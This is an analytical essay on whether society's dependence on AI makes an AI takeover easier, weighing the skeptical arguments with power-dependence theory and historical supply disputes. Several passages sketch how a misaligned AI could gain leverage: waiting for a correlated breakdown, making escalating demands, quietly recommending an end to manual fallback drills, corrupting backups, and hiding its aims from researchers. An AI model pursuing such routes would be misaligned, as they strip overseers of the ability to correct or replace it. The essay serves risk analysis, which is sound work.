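# Does Dependence on AI Make an AI Takeover Easier? The Skeptical Arguments

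## The claim that dependence on AI makes takeover easier

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over a society against the will of its people, who can no longer reverse it. Discussions of the danger usually focus on how good an AI system would have to be at planning, deceiving, hacking or designing weapons before it could overpower the people who built it. Some writers on AI safety add a claim about the society, the lowered-threshold thesis. It holds that AI systems would need less capability to take over a society whose power grids, hospitals, banks and armies cannot run without AI than to take over one where people still do this work.

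Skeptics reply that reliance on a supplier seldom gives the supplier political power, that many companies supply AI, and that people keep the legal right to replace a system or switch it off. They add that AI systems themselves need human labour and supplies, and that societies that depend on software have recovered from some very large software failures. How good these answers are depends on the version of the thesis, and its defenders have put forward rather different ones.

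### What the terms mean

Researchers often discuss takeover under the wider heading of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses that term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. For that to happen, some systems must have capabilities that let them undermine human control, and they must use them, either because somebody designed them to or because technical faults caused unintended behaviour. In January 2025, the experts judged these capabilities to be well beyond those of existing systems. A *misaligned* AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

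Takeover is narrower than loss of control. A misaligned system that copies itself onto rented servers and pays for them with stolen money is out of control, but it governs nobody. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects 40 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and grades the 12 that are concrete enough by economic cost, an admittedly imperfect measure of severity. It calls harm below about 1.4 billion dollars "deviation", great damage that people can eventually contain "bounded" loss of control, and permanent harm to humanity as a whole, with extinction as the main example, "strict" loss of control. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People then pull the systems offline and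 slowly recover, so the disaster is not a takeover.

A takeover also doesn't have to kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction and the collapse of civilisation from "permanent human disempowerment", in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. Humanity may stay alive and prosperous in that scenario.

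A society *depends* on a system when it relies on that system for a function it cannot stop or replace without serious loss. Two lengths of time strongly affect how dependent it is. The *endurance time* is how long the society can go without the function before the damage becomes intolerable, and the *restoration time* is how long it needs to bring the function back, whether by repair, replacement or manual work. A *fallback* is a tested way to perform the function without the usual system. If a town can last three days without piped water and would need three weeks to get its pumps running by hand, it depends heavily on whatever runs the pumps. If regular drills have cut those three weeks to one day, it depends on that system much less, even though the same AI still runs the pumps. Automation and dependence are therefore different, but much writing on the subject conflates them.

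The *takeover threshold* is the least capability and access that AI systems would need to take over a given society. It varies between societies because success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the ability of the attacker. The threshold is probably some way below the ability to win an open war against a united humanity, since humanity is seldom united and AI systems could take control in easier ways than by winning a war.

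Because the threshold has two parts, dependence could matter in two ways. Handing a system the controls gives it access that it would otherwise have to win for itself (an *access effect*). Losing the means to do without the system makes any given amount of access more useful to it, because cutting it off would do people too much harm (a *lock-in effect*). The access effect comes with automation and remains even when people have perfect fallbacks. It helps a system reach the threshold without changing the threshold itself, so only lock-in is dependence in the strict sense. Both effects reduce what the AI must achieve through its own cleverness, and versions of the thesis differ in which effect they rely on.

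### Versions of the thesis

The version with the most detailed account of the moment of takeover dates from 2019. In this account, training selects AI systems that perform well. A system that seeks influence would also perform well in order to be deployed, so some deployed systems may be influence-seekers. As long as society could recover from a general failure of automation, such a system does best by behaving well. Once society depends on automation too much to recover if many systems failed together, the system's incentives depend instead on how much influence it would have after the breakdown. The likely occasion is a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Recovery would first become impossible during such a shock, which would also push more and more automated systems into conditions unlike their training, where they would fail too. People would then face a set of capable systems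 that they could not get rid of. Avoiding this would take a large and expensive effort to reduce dependence beforehand.

In another version of the scenario, there is no breakdown, but a largely automated army does not respond to a general's order.

An obvious objection to the step about incentives is that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a general breakdown, so they might have reason to prevent one, and even to police each other. The incentives change only if some systems expect to be better placed after a breakdown than before it.

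A simpler version of the claim is that, other things equal, a misaligned system could more easily take control of factories, laboratories, vehicles, weapons and grids that run automatically than of ones that need people to operate them. When the system needs people, it has to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them, and any one of them may refuse or call the police. This seems right, but other things may not be equal, since a society with that much automation may also have AI-assisted means of detecting and stopping a rogue system.

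*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest account of lock-in. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to firms that accept it. AI-run operations then set a pace that only more AI can match, so systems that began by writing emails end up running departments and supply chains. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to do the work again. The paper calls this "irreversible entanglement" and compares it to the power grid, which a country could switch off only with immense harm to itself. Armies also come to depend on AI, because a force without AI would be no match for a force with it.

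The paper explicitly says that this happens through many small, sensible decisions and without a coup. A few paragraphs later it describes a hostile AI agent that hacks robots and spreads bioweapons, but entanglement plays no part in that scenario. Combining the two accounts gives the lowered-threshold thesis, in which the hostile agent arrives in a society too dependent on AI to switch it off. The paper does not combine them, and its account of entanglement alone is no evidence for the thesis.

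MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* comes closer to this claim. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to the development of ever more powerful AI, but the essay presents its author's own opinions. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than people in all intellectual capacities, will not have to seize anything, because humans "will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically" and will probably miss the chance to take them back. The author imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply follows the AI. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money. The same competitive pressure leads companies to connect the strongest available system to everything it can improve,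 so the first system strong enough to threaten humanity will probably already run large parts of the economy.

This gives the thesis only limited support, for two reasons. First, day trading rewards speed and punishes caution unusually strongly, whereas a water company that skips its checks gains less and risks poisoning its customers. Second, a superintelligence might be able to take over a society that had handed nothing over to it. The essay does support the narrower claim that a system which needs time and a good position before it becomes dangerous is likely to get both.

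*The Loss of Control Playbook* presents a recent version of the claim that doesn't assume superintelligence. It describes a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems already have so much access and so many permissions that only a catalyst is needed for humans to lose control.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defends a claim that is easy to confuse with the claim that dependence on AI makes takeover easier. It argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because they needed them as workers, consumers, soldiers and voters. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both explicit controls (voting, consumer choice) and implicit ones weaken, and people may end up with little influence while remaining sovereign in name. *Gradual disempowerment* is this loss of influence through step-by-step replacement,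 without a coordinated seizure of power.

Gradual disempowerment and the lowered-threshold thesis are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. People could drift into irrelevance without any AI system ever attempting a takeover, or they could stay firmly in charge of a highly automated society until one system attacks it through its water supply. Gradual disempowerment might still make takeover easier, since people with less influence are presumably worse at resisting, but that link still needs an argument. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors conceded that the relationship between gradual disempowerment and takeover risk "isn't very fleshed-out in the paper", and added that a good part of the reason for working on it was a belief that disempowerment raises that risk. The best-known work on creeping dependence therefore provides some useful mechanisms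 for the thesis, but no worked-out argument.

### Six premises

The full argument that dependence on AI makes a takeover easier combines these versions and has six premises. Each has a short name here because the premises face quite different objections.

1. *Reliance*: people rely on AI for essential functions, and would suffer serious loss before they could replace it.
2. *Leverage*: running such a function gives power over those who rely on it. Being able to cause harm is not enough; the harm, or the threat of it, has to win obedience.
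3. *Joint action*: enough of the systems would act together. AI comes from several *providers*, the companies or bodies that develop or serve models to others. Some of their models belong to one *model lineage*, which means that they share a base model, training data or training outputs. That makes a *common-cause failure* possible, in which several systems fail at once because of something they share. Whether they would also pursue a common aim is a further matter.
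4. *Lockout*: people with legal authority could not take the functions back. They would keep *formal authority*, the legal right to decide and to switch a system off, while *effective authority*, the actual influence over what happens, lay elsewhere.
5. *Staying power*: the AI systems could keep running through the conflict. *Self-sufficient AI*, with enough machinery to maintain and expand itself without human labour, would have no trouble here. Anything less needs the cooperation of some people, or stocks that outlast the resistance.
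6. *No way back*: society could not restore the functions or prepare alternatives in time. This covers repair during a crisis, and also the *adaptation time* before it, between a dependence becoming visible and its becoming too costly to reverse.

No version needs every premise in full.

| Version | Reliance | Leverage | Joint action | Lockout | Staying power | No way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
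| Correlated breakdown | yes | little | yes, at least joint failure | yes | yes | yes |
| Access to automated infrastructure | no, automation is enough | yes | only if control is spread over many systems | yes | yes | in part |
| Entanglement (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Handing over the keys (MIRI) | yes | in part | no, one system leads | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

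Lockout is the only premise that every version in the table needs, so an argument that legal authority stays effective would weaken them all. An argument that there are many varied AI providers would seriously weaken the correlated breakdown version but barely affect MIRI's essay, which expects one system to pull ahead. The table marks leverage "in part" for that essay because a superintelligence could use the infrastructure to build its own supply chains and would not need to bargain with anyone. The two versions that need neither leverage nor staying power involve no fight, and they are not accounts of takeover in the sense used here.

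### Two towns

Imagine two towns with the same population, river, pumps, police and council. Each is a whole society, with no neighbours to send water tankers or soldiers. A crew of operators runs the water works in one town, while an AI system runs them in the other, where the crew left years ago. Suppose a misaligned AI system tries to control each town by controlling its water. In the automated town, that system already runs the water works.

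| What the system must do | Staffed town | Automated town |
|---|---|---|
| Get control of the pumps and the chemical dosing | Break into the control network, or recruit, fool or threaten the operators | Nothing, it has control already |
| Know the plant well enough to run it | Study it without attracting notice | Nothing, it runs the plant daily |
| Keep people from running the plant by hand | Defeat a crew that works the valves every day | Obstruct people who may have lost the skills, the manuals and perhaps the valves |
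| Turn control of the water into obedience | Make a threat that residents believe and go on yielding to | The same |
| Keep the plant and its own computers going | Obtain power, chemicals and spare parts that residents would rather not deliver | The same |
| Hold on until residents can no longer reverse it | Prevent repairs, new wells and the smashing of its computers | The same, with more time if the town has no fallback |

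Having an AI system run the water works removes two of the six tasks and makes a third easier, but it does very little for the other three. Residents drink the same amount of water in both towns, so a human crew that controls the supply has as much leverage over them as an AI system would. If the crew could never use that leverage to rule the town, it is fair to ask why an AI system in the same position could.

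The example also separates the access effect from lock-in. Suppose the automated town keeps a small crew that runs the plant by hand one weekend a month. The first two rows do not change, since the AI still holds the controls and knows the plant. But running the plant by hand becomes roughly as hard as in the staffed town, and the extra time in the last row disappears. So the town can remove most of what dependence adds beyond automation by paying a few salaries. It is unclear how far this scales. A country has thousands of water works, and a hospital AI or a trading system may do things that no crew can do by hand.

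The example of the two towns cannot show anything about joint action by AI systems, because each town has only one water works. In a real country, the water works would run on different systems from different providers, and a misaligned system in one of them would have to get the others to cooperate or act without them.

### Takeover can be hard and dependence still make it easier

The thesis compares two societies, one more dependent on AI than the other. Many objections to it are objections to takeover in general: AI systems are not capable enough, will turn out to be well-behaved, or would face armies and police. Any of these may be correct, but an obstacle present in both societies is not by itself evidence about whether dependence makes takeover easier.

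Suppose that a takeover attempt has three stages, getting control of the plant, holding off the crew, and everything after that, and that all three must succeed. In the staffed town, let the chances of success be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, which are invented numbers. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. In the automated town, the first chance is 1 and the second perhaps 0.5, so the probability is 1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or one in 200. Takeover is still very unlikely in the automated town, but it is 25 times more likely than in the staffed one. If a skeptic shows that the last stage is harder, with a chance of, say, 0.0001, takeover is a hundred times less likely in both towns than these figures suggest, but the ratio between them is still 25.

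There is another way to model it, which is kinder to skeptics. Suppose that luck plays no part, and that each stage demands some level of capability below which the attempt simply fails. Then the threshold is set by the hardest stage:

T = max(t₁, t₂, t₃)

The demands are 4, 6 and 9 in the staffed town and 0, 3 and 9 in the automated town. Dependence reduces the total difficulty by more than a third, but the threshold is 9 in both towns.

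The truth is presumably somewhere between the two models, since nobody knows the levels exactly and success at one stage often helps with the next. But the comparison shows that a skeptic who argues from "takeover is hard" to "dependence makes it no easier" must identify a bottleneck, meaning a stage that is just as hard in the dependent society as in the other one and hard enough to decide the outcome by itself. The need for human labour and spare parts might be such a stage, and so might turning control over a service into obedience. The general observation that AI systems may turn out to be aligned is not, because it applies equally to both towns.

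The same standard applies to defenders of the thesis. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. Showing that a country cannot run its hospitals without AI would establish reliance, but defenders would still need to support the other five premises.

It also follows that dependence changes the outcome only for AI systems in a middle range of capability. Weaker systems could take over neither town, and stronger ones could take over both. By lowering the threshold for takeover, dependence could add years of danger if capabilities grow slowly through that range, but it hardly matters if they jump across it.

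### Three skeptical claims

People who reject the thesis may hold any of three positions, and an argument for one of them can be useless for another.

The strongest simple denial is that dependence does not lower the threshold for takeover at all. Defending it requires either a bottleneck of the kind just described, or proof both that the leverage premise fails completely and that the access given to AI is useless to an attacker. This is hard to defend because a single plausible route by which dependence helps a misaligned system would refute it.

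A more modest skeptic agrees that dependence on AI makes a takeover easier but thinks the effect is small. Fallbacks, a variety of providers, courts and spare parts may each cancel most, but not all, of the advantage that dependence gives an AI. The size of the effect matters in practice, because a small effect would not justify giving up much of what AI does for hospitals or power grids.

Dependence might instead make a takeover harder. A society that uses AI everywhere sees it go wrong in small ways early on, and each failure can lead to recalls, new rules and better monitoring. It also has AI tools for catching misbehaving AI. And a system that already holds a comfortable position may have more to lose from a failed attempt than one that starts with nothing. The best reply to the point about early failures is that more capable systems are better at avoiding behaviour that gets them caught,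 so a fall in incidents might mean either that the problem has gone away or that it has become harder to see. Early warnings and defensive tools also come from using AI, so a society that uses it but could stop would have them too. A dependent society can't stop, which makes a warning harder for it to act on. Only the system's having more to lose can come from dependence itself, and that deters a takeover only as long as the system expects to keep its position by behaving well.

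## When reliance on a supplier gives the supplier power

Towns rely on their water crews, but the crews don't govern the towns. Skeptics take this as evidence against the premise that reliance on a supplier gives the supplier power. It is good evidence if whatever stops the crews from taking power would also stop an AI system.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Sociologists have a well-known account of how reliance becomes power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, complained that his colleagues treated power as a possession, although the same person may dominate one neighbour and take orders from another. For him, power belongs to a relation between two people or groups. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

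Pab = Dba

A customer depends more on a supplier the more it wants what the supplier provides, and less the easier that is to get elsewhere. The cost of the alternative also matters, so a second supplier that charges ten times the price makes the customer only slightly less dependent. Emerson gave no formula for combining the customer's desire with the availability of alternatives, and called that an empirical question.

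Dependence usually runs in both directions, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). A town needs its water company, but the company also needs the town's payments, permits and workers. Emerson called the difference, Pab − Pba, A's power advantage. A supplier can therefore have a lot of power over its customers but no power advantage, if it depends on them just as much as they depend on it.

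He also thought that lopsided relationships are unstable. The stronger side will want to use its advantage, and once it does, the weaker side looks for a way out. It can learn to want the thing less, find other sources, give the stronger side a bigger stake in the relationship (for example through prestige, which is easy to give), or band together with other customers so that the supplier has nobody else to turn to. In one of his examples, home builders who all depend on a single lender are ready to welcome any new one. Sometimes, though, the weaker side's values shift until obeying the demands hurts less, and it stays as dependent as before.

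Emerson based his theory mostly on research into small groups, and the two experiments he cites are about conformity within groups. Those settings are very different from a government facing an ultimatum. His central equation is also nearly a definition, so it gives a reason to examine both sides' alternatives and needs but doesn't show how much a water crew could get.

The economist Albert Hirschman had already applied a similar idea to states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His "influence effect" is the power a country gains from being able to interrupt trade that its partner needs more than it does. His main example was Nazi Germany, which by 1938 accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany also paid high prices for Bulgarian goods that were hard to sell elsewhere, which gave Bulgarian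 exporters a reason to favour good relations with Germany.

Hirschman returned to the subject in 1978 and criticised himself for having stopped there. The smaller country cares much more about the relationship than the bigger one does, so it may try harder to escape it than the bigger one tries to maintain it. In the Bulgarian example, it is also hard to say how much trade contributed to the country's joining the Axis in 1941, because by then there was a German army across the Danube.

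### Four conditions

Neither Emerson nor Hirschman worked out exactly when a threat to withhold something succeeds, but a simple calculation goes quite far. Suppose that a supplier threatens to stop unless its customers grant a demand. Let C be the cost to them of granting it, and L the loss they would suffer before they found a replacement. Let p be the chance that the supplier stops if they refuse, and q the chance that it stops even if they give in. Customers who compare expected costs will give in when

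C < (p − q) × L

Suppose that losing its water would cost a town 100 million dollars, that p is 0.5 and that q is 0.1 (all invented numbers). The town should then be willing to pay up to 40 million to avoid the risk. It will probably give the crew a pay rise costing 2 million, but it will not let the crew run the town for ever, because residents presumably value governing themselves at far more than 40 million.

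Reliance therefore turns into political power under four conditions:

- *No substitute*: the customers can't replace the supply within their endurance time. Otherwise L is small.
- *Believable threat*: the supplier is able and willing to stop, and would carry on if it got its way. Otherwise p is low or q is high.
- *Protection from retaliation*: the customers can't hurt the supplier so badly that stopping would be foolish. Otherwise p is low again.
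- *Grantable demand*: somebody on the other side has the power to deliver what the supplier wants, at a cost below the harm. Otherwise C is too high.

Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. A trivial demand may succeed with only a mild threat, but a demand for control of the state succeeds only if all four conditions hold very strongly.

### Why electricity companies do not govern

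An electricity company passes the test of having no quick substitute, at least in most cities, but fails the others. A regulator typically controls its prices and can take away its licence. If it blacked out a city to get a minister dismissed, the government could seize the plant, pay the same engineers to run it and prosecute the directors. The company would also start losing revenue immediately. And its engineers would have to agree to cut power to their own homes and the hospitals that treat their parents, and many would refuse.

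Dependence can even work against the supplier. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, point out that people who depend on an electricity company want the state to check its power, since they can't switch to another supplier if it raises prices. Emerson's theory explains why the company would find it hard to overcome this support for the state. He imagines a dean who can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. Similarly, people accept that a utility may cut off a household that doesn't pay, but hardly anyone would accept a blackout meant to bring down a mayor.

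Internet platforms are harder to seize, especially when they are based abroad, but most gain little power from people's reliance on them because people can find substitutes or do without. A country can go without a social network for months. Losing it would annoy many people and ruin some small businesses, but essential services such as water would continue.

### Four attempts

On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. Their union wanted a raise of $10,000 a year for each controller, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. Strikes by federal employees were illegal, and President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return. He then dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The strikers obtained nothing, and within three months the government had stripped the union of its right to represent controllers. Supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work and military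 controllers kept the airports open, and airlines flew at least half of their scheduled flights from the first days. Rebuilding the workforce took years, longer than any reasonable endurance time for a full shutdown, but the reduced service made the government's endurance time much longer.

Meta got more of what it wanted in Australia, though it had a much weaker hold there. In February 2021, the Australian parliament was about to pass a law that could force large platforms to pay news publishers, with an arbitrator setting the price if talks failed. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook in Australia for about eight days. The block also removed content from the pages of health departments and emergency services, just before the country began its Covid vaccinations. After talks with the company, the government amended the bill to require ministers to consider a platform's existing deals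 with publishers before applying the law to it, and to give a month's notice. The amendments also required mediation before arbitration. Meta restored the news and signed deals with several publishers.

Australians could still read the news on any news website, so a lack of substitutes explains little of Meta's success. Meta succeeded because the government gave up very little in the amendments, and because news was such a small part of Facebook that the company could easily have kept up the block. Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta blocked news there too. Two years later, both the law and the block were still in place.

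Russia had far more leverage over Europe. It supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. In the second half of that year Gazprom, the state gas company, met its long-term contracts but sold little extra gas and left its European storage sites unusually empty. After invading Ukraine, Russia demanded payment in roubles, and in April 2022 it cut off Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused. In June it began reducing the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, and by early September it had shut the pipeline down. A Kremlin spokesman blamed Western sanctions and made clear that full supplies depended on lifting them.

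Some European buyers did open accounts at a Russian bank that converted their payments into roubles. But Europe kept its sanctions and its military aid to Ukraine. It bought liquefied gas from elsewhere at very high prices, burned less gas, and filled its storage before the winter. Germany had no terminals for liquefied gas, and opened its first in December 2022, about ten months after deciding it needed them. By 2023 Russia's share of the EU's gas imports had fallen to about 15%, and Gazprom reported its first annual loss since 1999. This is close to Hirschman's 1978 argument that the weaker side works harder to escape. But Europe had money, a mild winter and some warning, while poorer countries that were outbid for liquefied gas had blackouts.

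The fourth case is the only one that involves AI, and the roles are partly reversed, since the customer made the main demand. According to a court petition by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, the US Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. So Anthropic withheld permission for those two uses and kept supplying the model for everything else.

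Talks broke down in February 2026. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and that the label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The company's own contract was worth up to $200 million. A few days earlier, Hegseth had proposed the quite different step of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

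The courts have split over the label, which the department applied under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but said the department was free to choose another AI vendor. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The judges still thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could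 in theory push updates to it.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted from three earlier cases that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

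Meanwhile, the department was replacing Claude. As of 11 September, it was poised to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, about seven months after the break (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military had kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November, a senior Pentagon official told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

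Anthropic has kept its two restrictions and lost most of its military business. The company itself estimates the cost at billions of dollars. It could evidently bear the loss, since it raised 81.3 billion dollars in a stock market listing on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The case shows that a determined government can find another AI supplier within months, even for classified work. It also suggests that stopping overnight would have hurt the military, since it kept using Anthropic's product in a war even though it called the company a security risk. Anthropic never threatened to cut off the service, so nobody knows what such a threat would have achieved, but Hegseth's proposal suggests how the government might have responded.

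| Case | No substitute | Believable threat | Protection from retaliation | Grantable demand | What the supplier won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controllers, 1981 | no, a reduced service was enough | yes | no | yes, but expensive | nothing |
| Meta in Australia, 2021 | no | yes | largely | yes, and cheap | amendments to a law |
| Russian gas, 2021–22 | nearly, for one winter | yes | in part | payment in roubles yes, lifting sanctions hardly | roubles from some buyers |
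| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | for some months | no threat to stop the service | no | yes, but the Pentagon refused | kept its terms, lost the customer |

Meta, the supplier that people could most easily do without, had the biggest success in the table. This fits the calculation above, because Meta asked for little. None of the four suppliers asked to control a state or came close to doing so. But four well-known disputes are a small sample, and they leave out the strikes by essential workers that did defeat governments, as well as any case in which a government gave way before anyone had withheld anything.

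### Political influence through loyal users

Culpepper and Thelen study these quiet cases. They argue that the largest platforms have political power without making threats. People use these services every day and like them, so politicians avoid rules that might take the convenience away. This "platform power" rests on the "tacit allegiance" of users, which makes it different from lobbying and from the power of a factory owner who might move jobs abroad. A supplier can thus gain influence because its customers like the service. The comparison with electricity companies misses this, since few people feel any attachment to theirs.

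In support, Culpepper and Thelen cite surveys from 2018. Platform companies took five of the top six places in a global ranking of brands, and 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while only 39% wanted the government to do it. These figures show that people liked and trusted the companies, but not that politicians held back because of it. They describe their work as mainly conceptual and say that platform power is too recent for systematic tests, so they offer case studies instead. Still, companies have acted as if the theory were true. When Thelen was interviewed for Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, for example, Google was using its own services to lobby Australians against the law on paying for news.

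Culpepper and Thelen expect users' loyalty to fail when an issue sets users' interests against the company's, or leads people to think as citizens instead of consumers. Companies had been lobbying over a European privacy law with little public attention until 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence had collected data through the big platforms. The resulting anger helped to strengthen the law. After the 2018 scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, California passed a privacy law within a week of its drafting.

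This kind of influence falls short of control of the state, because the government can still change the rules a company gets this way. The Australian parliament, for example, could have reversed its amendments the following year. After a takeover, people could no longer reverse anything. Platform power is also a poor way to get from influence to control, because it depends on politicians' fear of losing votes. An AI system that made elections meaningless would remove politicians' reason to care what its users think.

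Still, platform power could help a misaligned AI at an earlier stage. Suppose researchers suspect a popular AI system of hiding its aims, and hundreds of millions of people use it for work, medical advice and company. A minister who wanted to withdraw it on suspicion would face far more angry voters than one who wanted to fine an electricity company, so the system wouldn't have to threaten anyone. If it did try extortion, for example by threatening to stop the hospitals, its users would turn against it at once.

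### What an AI system would have that a company lacks

The clearest difference between an AI system and a company is that the AI system's threat to cut off a service could be more believable. Directors who want to black out a city need the agreement of engineers who live there. An AI system that runs the grid needs nobody's agreement, has no family at risk and may not care about lost revenue. But it needs electricity and working computers, so it has some reason to avoid a blackout. An open threat would also reveal that the system is misaligned, which gives it a strong reason to stay quiet if it expects people to shut it down afterwards.

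Retaliation against an AI system is also more likely to interrupt the service. Europe could freeze Russian assets and go on buying Russian gas, and a government can fine a water company while the taps keep running. Fines and prison have no effect on an AI system. The main ways to punish it are to switch it off, retrain it or replace it with another model, and each of these interrupts the service unless there is a substitute. So a society that has no substitute for the system largely loses the ability to punish it too. The company that made the system would normally be on people's side and would help to replace it, an advantage that Europe lacked against Gazprom.

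Any kind of supplier can be hard to replace, but dependence on AI could make this more likely. In 1981 the American government replaced striking air traffic controllers with supervisors and military controllers who already knew the job. If software had done that job for twenty years, there might have been nobody left who knew it. One AI system might also run several services at once, whereas the controllers ran only air traffic. And it could interfere with the alternatives, for example by corrupting the manuals and backups that a replacement would need. How many other AI systems could step in is a separate question, and the Pentagon's seven months are encouraging only for functions that can wait that long or keep running during the change.

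An AI system would find it harder than a company to make a demand that a government could grant. Meta asked for amendments, which a government can pass in a week. No office-holder can hand over lasting control of a society, because millions of people would have to keep obeying afterward. Residents would also have little reason to expect the water to keep flowing once they had given up the means to insist on it. C is therefore enormous and q may be nearly as high as p, so even a very large L might not be enough. This obstacle is about as large in the automated town as in the staffed one, so it is a serious candidate for the bottleneck that skeptics need, at least against a takeover by open ultimatum. It is a much weaker objection to the correlated breakdown version of the thesis, in which the systems barely need to bargain.

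A defender of the thesis can reply that the system would make its demands one at a time, perhaps starting with a postponed audit, then more computing power, then access to the backup pumps. A frightened government could grant each of these, and some of them would make the next demand harder to refuse by removing a substitute. A skeptic can object that the first threat would set off a search for alternatives, as it did in Europe in 2022. But that search takes time, which is a bigger problem for a town with three days of water than it was for Europe, which had gas in storage.

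The system might also avoid threats. Suppose it recommends ending the manual drills at the water works to save money, and the council agrees. Without the drills, the town's restoration time goes from one day back to three weeks, and nobody starts looking for a substitute because there has been no threat to prompt them.

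## Operators of essential services who defeated governments

Workers who ran essential services have brought down governments, which none of the suppliers in those four disputes did. Anyone who says that being relied on seldom gives power has to explain how these workers did it.

### The Ulster strike

In January 1974, a new government called the Executive took office in Northern Ireland. It was shared between unionists, mostly Protestants who wanted the region to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, mainly Catholics who hoped for a united Ireland. Many other unionists opposed it, partly because a planned Council of Ireland would give the Irish Republic a say in the region's affairs. On 14 May the regional Assembly rejected a motion against these arrangements by 44 votes to 28, and a little-known group announced a general strike starting the next morning.

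The group was the Ulster Workers' Council (UWC), which Anderson's *Fourteen May Days* (1994) describes as a very small and informal committee. Its leader, shipyard shop steward Harry Murray, recruited oil workers by walking four miles through Belfast harbour until he met "two blokes" who would come to a meeting. On the first morning most people ignored the strike call and went to work, but the UWC had the support of manual workers in the power stations.

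These workers cut the supply in stages, planning to bring the region's consumption down from about 725 megawatts to roughly 400. By lunchtime on the first day output was down to 60% of normal, and factories without power were sending people home. Anderson points out that this was a lock-out, not a strike. Protestant paramilitaries stopped much of the remaining work by blocking roads and threatening people who kept working. By 20 May output had fallen to about a third of normal (Melaugh, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*). The next day the minister of commerce warned the Assembly that only two power stations were still running, each supplying its own part of a divided grid, and that either part could collapse at any moment (Hume, *Workers' Council Strike*, 1974). Many of the staff at one of them, Coolkeeragh, were willing to work, but *Debate raged on how to handle strikers* (Phoenix) reports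 that the minister had heard the other station, Ballylumford, would close completely if they did.

The government planned to replace strikers with soldiers, and the army had troops ready at 48 hours' notice. The plan failed because it covered only unskilled and semi-skilled jobs and assumed that technical managers would stay. The Department of Commerce's *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), a review by the ministry responsible for energy, records that middle managers at the Belfast and Ballylumford stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops moved in. Saboteurs could also have attacked the power lines almost anywhere. After the strike, the army estimated that it would need at least two years to train soldiers for every vital job in the electricity system, and that even this might not be enough.

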